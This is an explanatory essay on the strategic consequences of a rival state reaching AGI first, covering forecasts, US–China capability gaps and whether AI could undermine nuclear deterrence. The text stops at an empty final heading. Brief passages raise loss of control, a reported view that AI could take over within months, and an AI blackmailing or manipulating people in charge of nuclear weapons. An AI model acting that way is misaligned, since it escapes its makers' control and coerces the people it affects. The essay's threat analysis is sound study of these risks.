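# If a rival state reaches AGI first: the likely consequences, and whether warnings of catastrophe make conflict likelier

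## What it means to reach AGI first, and the two questions this raises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all aim to build it. Because such a system could speed up science, industry and weapons development, many people in the United States now describe its development as a race between countries, chiefly the United States and China. Some think it would be a disaster if China built it first. Others think a country could tolerate coming second, or that the race itself is the greater danger.

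### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The definition above follows Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and sets a higher bar than the looser phrase "human-level AI". In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) objects to that phrase because people's abilities vary too much for there to be a single human level. He adds that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine that matches people at one task may be far better than them at another and much worse at a third. Aguirre prefers to ask whether a system combines autonomy (it acts without supervision), generality (it copes with many kinds of task, including new ones) and intelligence (it does them well), all at the level of top human experts. No living person would meet this standard, which is closer to what a large group of leading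 experts could do together.

Commercial definitions can be quite different. Aguirre notes that leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. These differences matter for any talk of a race, because people who define AGI differently can disagree about who has reached it. A few writers already maintain that AGI has arrived.

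Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress is rapid and each advance speeds up the next.

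If a laboratory had an AI system that could do the work of its own researchers, it could run as many copies as its computers would hold. The copies could find better training methods and produce a better system, whose copies could find better methods still. A similar loop could occur in hardware if AI systems designed better chips or worked out how to manufacture more of them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything, and that having ideas faster doesn't by itself speed up the building of factories.

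### First to do what?

A country could be first to train an AGI, first to deploy it widely in its economy, or first to turn it into military power, and these need not be the same country. Suppose an American company finishes training an AGI in January but keeps it in the laboratory because it is unsure whether the system is safe. Chinese intelligence copies the training method, and by summer firms across China are running a comparable system in factories, banks and hospitals while the American one is still being tested. Both countries buy military equipment slowly, so their armed forces have changed little. A third country, which has a small army but buys equipment quickly, rents access to one of the systems and within the year is using it to plan air defence and direct drones, becoming the first to strengthen its army with AGI.

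Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, has already kept some models for internal use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that it finished training between July and October 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if American companies train a fully automated AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for it and perhaps the finished model.

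People who warn about a rival reaching AGI first usually have military power in mind, in particular a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority large enough to dominate all other states. Whether training the first AGI would provide that advantage depends a good deal on whether there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress feeds on itself. If progress stays gradual, the first country to train AGI has a head start, but its value depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly the country can put the model to use. If there is an intelligence explosion, the laboratory that trains the first AGI might reach superintelligence before anyone else has finished installing AGI in their factories, and another country's skill at deploying AGI would hardly matter.

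It may also be hard to know who is first. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. Assessments of what a model can do are also imprecise and often wrong. A country could be ahead without its rivals noticing, or think it is behind when it is not.

### The consequences and the warning

People tend to conflate two questions in public debate. The first is what would happen to other states if a rival reached AGI first. The second is whether officials, companies and writers make hostility between the states more likely when they say that this would be a catastrophe.

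Whether the warning is true and what effect it has are separate questions. Its truth depends on the technology and on what the rival would do with it, while its effect depends on who hears it, whether they believe it and what they can do next. Even if a state with AGI really would dominate the rest, a government that says so in public gives its own generals a reason to act before the rival finishes. It also gives the rival a reason to hurry and to expect sabotage. Rendall and colleagues see a risk of this kind in the present talk of a race. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

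If the warning is false and policymakers dismiss it, nothing happens. Rendall and colleagues think such disbelief is rather likely, because policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will tend to treat it as science fiction. They think this disbelief may lower the risk of preventive war (a war that a state starts now because it expects its enemy to be much stronger later).

A false warning can also do harm if people believe it. The same paper argues that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. A true warning, on the other hand, might lead governments to negotiate or to guard their laboratories better. So we can't conclude that a warning is false because it is dangerous, or that it should be spread widely because it is true.

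"Warnings of catastrophe" can also mean two different things. A warning about the rival says that disaster follows if the other state reaches AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's short version from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan doesn't state the disaster, but it implies that the loser loses everything. A warning about the technology says that catastrophe may follow whoever gets there first. Aguirre's essay contains a clear example: "If this race continues much longer, there is an inevitable winner: AI itself". He fears loss of control, meaning that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and the makers cannot stop them. That danger depends little on the makers' nationality.

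The two warnings seem to call for opposite policies, speed in one case and restraint in the other, but in practice people combine them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays Rendall and colleagues discuss, argued that the United States should race partly to build a lead that would later give it time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues accept that a rival might overtake the United States and list this as one of three dangers, alongside war and loss of control, but they still oppose racing.

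Warnings about the rival probably also create more hostility than warnings about the technology, because they present the other country as an enemy, while the technology is a problem both governments share. But warnings about the technology can also give a government a motive to attack a foreign laboratory, if they convince it that the laboratory's carelessness could kill everyone. The government would have this motive even if it had no view about the other side's political ambitions.

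### AI doing AI research in late 2026

All this would be less urgent if AGI were clearly decades away. The most detailed recent evidence on its timing comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people.

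METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably counted for more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

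The headline estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which research often lacks. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that only doubled. Some of the gap may arise because researchers still have to wait for experiments and computers, and some because enthusiastic employees overestimated their gains.

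Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much, and he noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Unless it has spies, a foreign government trying to judge how close Anthropic is to an intelligence explosion has the same redacted text as everyone else.

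The companies' own disclosures point the same way. Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing that precedes a US stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own work is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets the figures as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. OpenAI published a safety report on its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. According to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

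### How far the forecasts differ

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts within days of METR's assessment. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of the group gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined above, will exist before 2028.

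This forecast is uncertain, partly because its biggest single input, METR's assessment, is uncertain. Less than three months earlier, the group's model had given a probability of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer, and they say they have not worked out why it missed. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

Others moved in the same direction, though most did not go as far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complains that people quote dates for different milestones as if they were the same. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The safety researcher Paul Christiano went further than any of them. According to Zvi, he thinks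 AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. He looks at internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long the real tasks that AI completes would take a person. He reports that the length of tasks AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the well-known forecasts implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so his evidence and METR's largely concern different companies and could both be right.

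The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey gave a later date still, with a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That estimate is older than everything else cited here, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimated timelines have shortened quickly in recent years. Even so, serious forecasts differ by about twenty years.

The short forecasts have reached people who plan for war. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a story for the trade sites Nextgov and Defense One, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. An official who believes this, rather than the 2047 figure, has reason to consider a warning about China's progress in this year's contingency plans instead of leaving it to a successor.

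## How long a lead would last

Officials planning for a Chinese AGI need some idea of how long China would be the only country to have one. Past technological leads have tended not to last. According to a newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, rivals eroded both Britain's monopoly on machinery and American dominance in semiconductors through imitation. Anyone who expects disaster from coming second has to explain why an AGI lead would be different.

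### Why a small lead might grow

Suppose two laboratories are four months apart when the leader's AI systems become good enough to take over its research. For the next four months, the leader's research moves at machine speed while the follower's still depends on people. When the follower automates its own research, it is still four months behind, but the gap in capability is much larger than it was at the start.

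In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project's chances of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depended mainly on how fast AI went from human level to superintelligence. He used the term for an advantage that would allow "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). He thought one project would probably finish this transition before the next began if it took days or weeks, but that several would probably go through it at the same time if it took many years.

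Forethought, a research organisation, considers whether a country could reach the same position through economic growth, without fighting. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. AGI could change this. Once machines do both the thinking and the physical work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and its growth rate rises with its size. Forethought uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that all countries share. Suppose one country starts at twice the size of another. The formula gives the larger country infinite output at a finite date, at which point it no longer describes anything real. Halfway to that date, the larger country is three times the size of the smaller one, and nine-tenths of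 the way there, it is eleven times the size.

The essay, which its author calls speculative, then qualifies this result. Countries trade, so the outcome depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The author thinks the United States might reach about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and notes that America and its allies together already exceed half. Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country can make advanced chips alone, but an economy that doubled every year would soon recover the loss.

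The author is fairly convinced by one objection, that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover. The author tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the copying. The author also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

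*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models the same problem with two competing economies. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. If these loops are weak compared with imitation and investment delays, the follower catches up. If they are strong enough to pass a threshold, even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion is enough to pass the threshold, but experience and reinvested profits can also be enough without an explosion. Because many of the real values are unknown, Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions. The results show that lasting dominance is possible, but they don't establish how likely it is. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably.

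### How far China is behind

Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

Estimates from 2026 fall in the same range. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In June another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched what a Western model had achieved about four months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The same article reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to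 ten months behind on private ones. Laboratories can prepare for tests whose questions they have seen. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a milder practice as standard across much of the industry, in which companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

Other reports put the American lead at anywhere from 2.7% to 28%. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3% in October, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives late November scores from a different index, by the firm Artificial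 Analysis, of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one, a difference of 28%. It notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and that American companies had released stronger models. Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the test is. If most of the questions are easy for both models, their scores will be close even if one is much better at the difficult ones.

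A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it also depends on when it is measured. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so progress comes in steps. In Epoch's data, a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3, a level American models had reached around April, so the lag was three or four months. In December DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a level that was by then about eight months old. Rankings are just as unstable. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by September.

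A reasonable estimate is that America's released models are six to nine months ahead of China's. Tom's Hardware says the gap may now be growing towards nine months, though it doesn't explain how it got that number. The gap between the best models inside the laboratories could be longer, since Anthropic, for one, has kept some of its models for internal use. China would have to close the gap, by research or theft, before it could take the lead, and American companies would then probably be close behind.

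### Open models and closed ones

The gap between China and America differs from the gap between open and closed models, though people often confuse the two. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed one keeps it on its own computers and sells access. The two gaps overlap because the best open models are currently Chinese, but Alibaba has also released closed models and some American companies release open ones.

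Epoch AI finds that open models have been an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the frontier in general capability since January 2026. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Both lags can be right if closed models improved in large jumps this year, because a jump immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now.

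*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only cybersecurity skills. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Tom's Hardware repeats that number as a gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but it applies only to cybersecurity.

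The gap between closed and open models measures how long a capability takes to reach everyone, including small states and criminals. If someone published a good enough model, a country that led in closed models could lose its advantage over these groups even if its main rival never caught up.

### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/d) times as capable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports estimated doubling times of 4.2 months for software tasks, from METR, and 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks, from AISI. AISI added that the newest models had beaten its trend. With the doubling time rounded to four months, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable.

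If the leader automates its research and speeds up tenfold while the follower continues as before, the leader's capability doubles every 0.4 months. The follower needs four months to reach the level at which the leader sped up. In that time the leader's capability doubles ten times, growing by a factor of 1,024. If the follower then automates and speeds up tenfold too, the leader's capability stays at about 1,000 times the follower's.

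| Lead | Both double every four months | Leader alone speeds up tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 185,000 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | about 5.9 million |

The larger numbers are not reliable forecasts, because the calculation assumes that the leader never runs short of chips, data or ideas. If progress slowed near some limit, the follower would catch up quickly. The calculation also assumes a tenfold speed-up. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times. If the leader alone sped up by that much, a four-month lead would amount to a factor of about 3.7.

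What doubles is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which METR and AISI measure by how long the tasks would take a person. If the follower's AI can do a day's work unaided, a factor of 1,000 means that the leader's can do a project that would take one person about four years. That would be a huge advantage, but it wouldn't make the leader's country a thousand times stronger. Epoch's index rises in a straight line, so on that measure the same four-month lead is a gap of just under 5 points rather than a multiple.

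Benchmark scores are an incomplete measure of national power, which also depends on a country's factories, energy, soldiers and allies, and on whether its army has bought anything that uses the new AI. AISI cautioned that its tests don't show how models would perform against well-defended company networks, let alone against another state. A rival with nuclear weapons might still be able to deter a country with much better AI.

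### How a follower could catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to imitate. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Publication also helps followers. According to Forethought, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model and one graph of how performance rose with computing time made similar systems much easier to build. China also has many potential imitators. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers and three leading American ones, so crippling one Chinese developer would achieve little.

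The usual reply is that imitation would be too slow. A commenter under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that people leak, spy and copy at human speed, so if the leader made years of progress in a few months, followers would be copying technology that was already obsolete. The commenter also expects a country deeper into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. Companies can make imitation harder too. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning.

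This reply is convincing for ordinary copying but much less so for theft of the finished model, because the thief gets everything the leader has learned up to that day. In the example above, the leader's advantage would fall from a factor of 1,000 to about 6 if the follower needed one month to steal the model and get it running, and had enough chips to use it equally well. A lead of this kind would therefore depend largely on the leader's security, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that it would keep China out.

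Chips give the United States a better defence, because a stolen model is of limited use without computers to run many copies of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases as a result. When running a model, Nvidia's Rubin chip can on paper do about 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. But DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese researchers' skill at getting more out of domestic hardware could weaken American restrictions. China's shortage of chips also makes a long Chinese lead less likely, because if China trained the first AGI, it would have fewer machines to run it on than the Americans trying to copy it.

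Other critics doubt that inventing something first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, mainly by spreading them through the economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. If they are right, a nine-month lead would end before the leader's economy had changed much.

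Sytsma's model suggests that the country that adopts AI fastest could build a lasting advantage, even if another country invented the technology, because using AI improves it and pays for more hardware. An intelligence explosion, however, would make skill at adopting AI matter less, but the leader would still need factories to turn superintelligence into military equipment.

Many of those factories are abroad. Forethought expects that an American AGI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials in other countries, and that American companies would compete fiercely to sell it there. An AI might tell German workers how to build robots in a German factory, and then Germany would have the robots. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of money and perhaps customers to China. These companies are also close competitors.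 Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index, and a Google model had just tied Anthropic's next best model.

### What the winner would do with the time

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, grants that America could beat China to AGI by a year or two and asks, "Then what?" Once AGI exists, everyone knows it is possible and has some idea of how to build it. China would declare an emergency and start its own crash programme. Gwern wants supporters of a race to say plainly what America would do in the meantime, and why they think its government would actually do it.

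Gwern considers several ways America could respond if it had the lead. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, or persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and then bomb the laboratories. It could also buy China off by sharing the technology, or do nothing and enjoy economic growth of over 10% until China's AGIs arrived. Gwern suspects that governments would choose something easy and temporary, and doesn't accept "ask the AGI" as a plan, since the AGI could only suggest options that the government was already unwilling to carry out. The precedent is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union wanted because America had got it first. The only plan that might have preserved America's monopoly was an immediate nuclear attack on Moscow, which America was never going to carry out.

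Forethought's essay suggests that a leading country could become dominant peacefully by outgrowing everyone else. But a year of 10% growth would make it only 10% richer, which would give it little power over its rivals. To become dominant within a year, the country would need its economy to double every few months or faster, and it would have to keep the technology from everyone else during that time. Aschenbrenner instead proposes using the lead to make AI safe. That requires the leader to slow down while its rival catches up, and the proposal doesn't explain what happens once the rival has done so. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes "not much" among the possible sequels to the first AGI. In that scenario, bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up, and governments adapt without much difficulty.

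Gwern's challenge is hardest to answer if progress stays gradual, because the winner then has only a short head start. An intelligence explosion would give the winner more options, but most of the ones that would keep it ahead involve stopping the other side by force or sabotage. A government that wanted to stay first would have to choose one within months, and its rival would know this.

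## Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The first state to reach AGI could lose cities to nuclear retaliation if it used force to hold back a nuclear-armed rival, however good its AI is. Anyone who expects that state to dominate the others therefore has to show that its lead in AI would give it a military advantage that nuclear weapons could not offset.

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In 1991, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's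 technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks.

If a century of progress took a decade, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of military technology. At the same pace, America's current lead of six to nine months would amount to only five to seven and a half years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might still be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

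Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy even a nuclear deterrent before the enemy could use it. In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

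### What a second strike requires

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. As long as both sides have it, attacking first is suicidal. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, considered whether AI could eliminate this capability in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*, and explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They note that states protect their weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks.

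The political scientist James Fearon explains why the ability to defeat nuclear deterrence would matter so much in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025). Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. In these auctions, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

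If Fearon is right, a country that used AGI to outgrow the rest of the world still could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up anything vital. Winter-Levy similarly points out that the American economy is about 15 times larger than Russia's, yet there are firm limits on what the United States can make Russia do.

To escape retaliation, an attacker could destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, shoot down the missiles after launch, block the launch order, or combine these methods. The attack has to work almost perfectly, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

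Suppose a country keeps its weapons in 100 places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To be 99% sure of complete success, it would need a 99.99% chance against each target. In reality, failures would often occur together, for example because one kind of decoy fooled every sensor. This would raise the chance of complete success above 37%, but an attack that failed would leave many weapons intact instead of one or two.

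### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. An attacker would have to find every submarine on patrol across tens of millions of square miles, and follow them until it could destroy them all at once.

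AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of instruments. These could include sonar, detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up a submarine's wake at the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds satellites with lasers that could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow them.

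A country could make its submarines harder to find by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them and interfere with foreign drones. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put missile-armed ones in large lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

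Mobile launchers are easier to see from above but can hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. They are easy to destroy once an attacker knows exactly where they are. Pimpale thinks the same radar satellites could track them. The defender could respond with more launchers and many cheap decoys. Aschenbrenner's tiny drones would avoid some of these difficulties by searching on the ground, but they would have to cross a continent, stay powered and report what they found without anyone noticing.

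All this equipment would take years to build. Pimpale reports that the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, and he expects AI to make the whole project affordable around the mid-2030s. Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a Defense Department forecast that China will likely have as many deployable warheads as the United States by about the same time, so an American attack would probably have to hit many more targets than it would now. The project could become affordable sooner than Pimpale expects. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he assumes that AI will not automate much engineering design until the mid-2030s, but some of the forecasters in the first section expect AI to automate all white-collar work well before then. Even if the designs were ready in 2028, the satellites and underwater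 drones would still have to be built.

### Stopping the missiles

A state with a missile defence that stopped every missile would not need to find its rival's submarines. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. But the other 1% is three missiles, and if they had carried nuclear warheads, Israel could have lost its largest cities.

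The defence would not need to be perfect if a first strike had already destroyed most of the enemy's missiles. If ten warheads survived and the defence had a 99% chance of stopping each one, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that at least one got through. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States considered this idea in the 1980s and abandoned it because of the cost, but is now pursuing a similar one in its Golden Dome programme.

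Pimpale's argument depends on what each side has to spend to cancel out the other's weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence can't keep up. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the missile builder couldn't keep up.

That would be a hundredfold fall in the cost of an interceptor. Elsewhere in the article, Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. He bases this on the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut their production costs by at least two-thirds. Pimpale thinks AI would make components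 much cheaper too, and he notes that an instrument satellites use for navigation can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This makes large savings plausible, but he doesn't show that they would produce a hundredfold fall.

The missile builder also has cheap ways to make interception harder. Fearon mentions decoys, missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably, and weapons that partly orbit the Earth before coming down. A state could avoid missile defences altogether by using underwater drones or smuggling small nuclear devices into enemy territory in advance. He observes that governments have never managed to stop drug smuggling, and he seems to doubt that AGI could detect every smuggled weapon.

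### Attacking the chain of command

Cyberattack is the fastest of these methods because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a military with older technology by hacking it, before their owner had used them for much else. If so, cyberattack is the only method that could clearly be carried out within a lead of a few months.

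The attacker would have to get into systems that are largely disconnected from outside networks and disable all the important ones at once. Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary. To remove the threat for good, the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy's engineers restored communications. It would still need to find the submarines and launchers, though it might have more time.

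States can separate their command systems from other networks more strictly, and can protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Crews can also program missiles before launch so that nobody needs to contact them in flight. Cutting off the leadership may not prevent a launch. Rendall and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated the decision to retaliate.

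According to the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026), the United States is replacing the old analogue parts of its nuclear command system with digital ones, which probably gives hackers more to attack. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over early-warning systems outright, but could use AI to find flaws that let it delay or confuse them. That would be dangerous, since a confused warning system might report an attack that wasn't happening.

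An AI might also blackmail or manipulate the people in charge of the weapons. Fearon says he isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI that could control people's minds, but he doubts that nuclear deterrence would then be among our five biggest problems.

### Why the sceptics expect deterrence to survive

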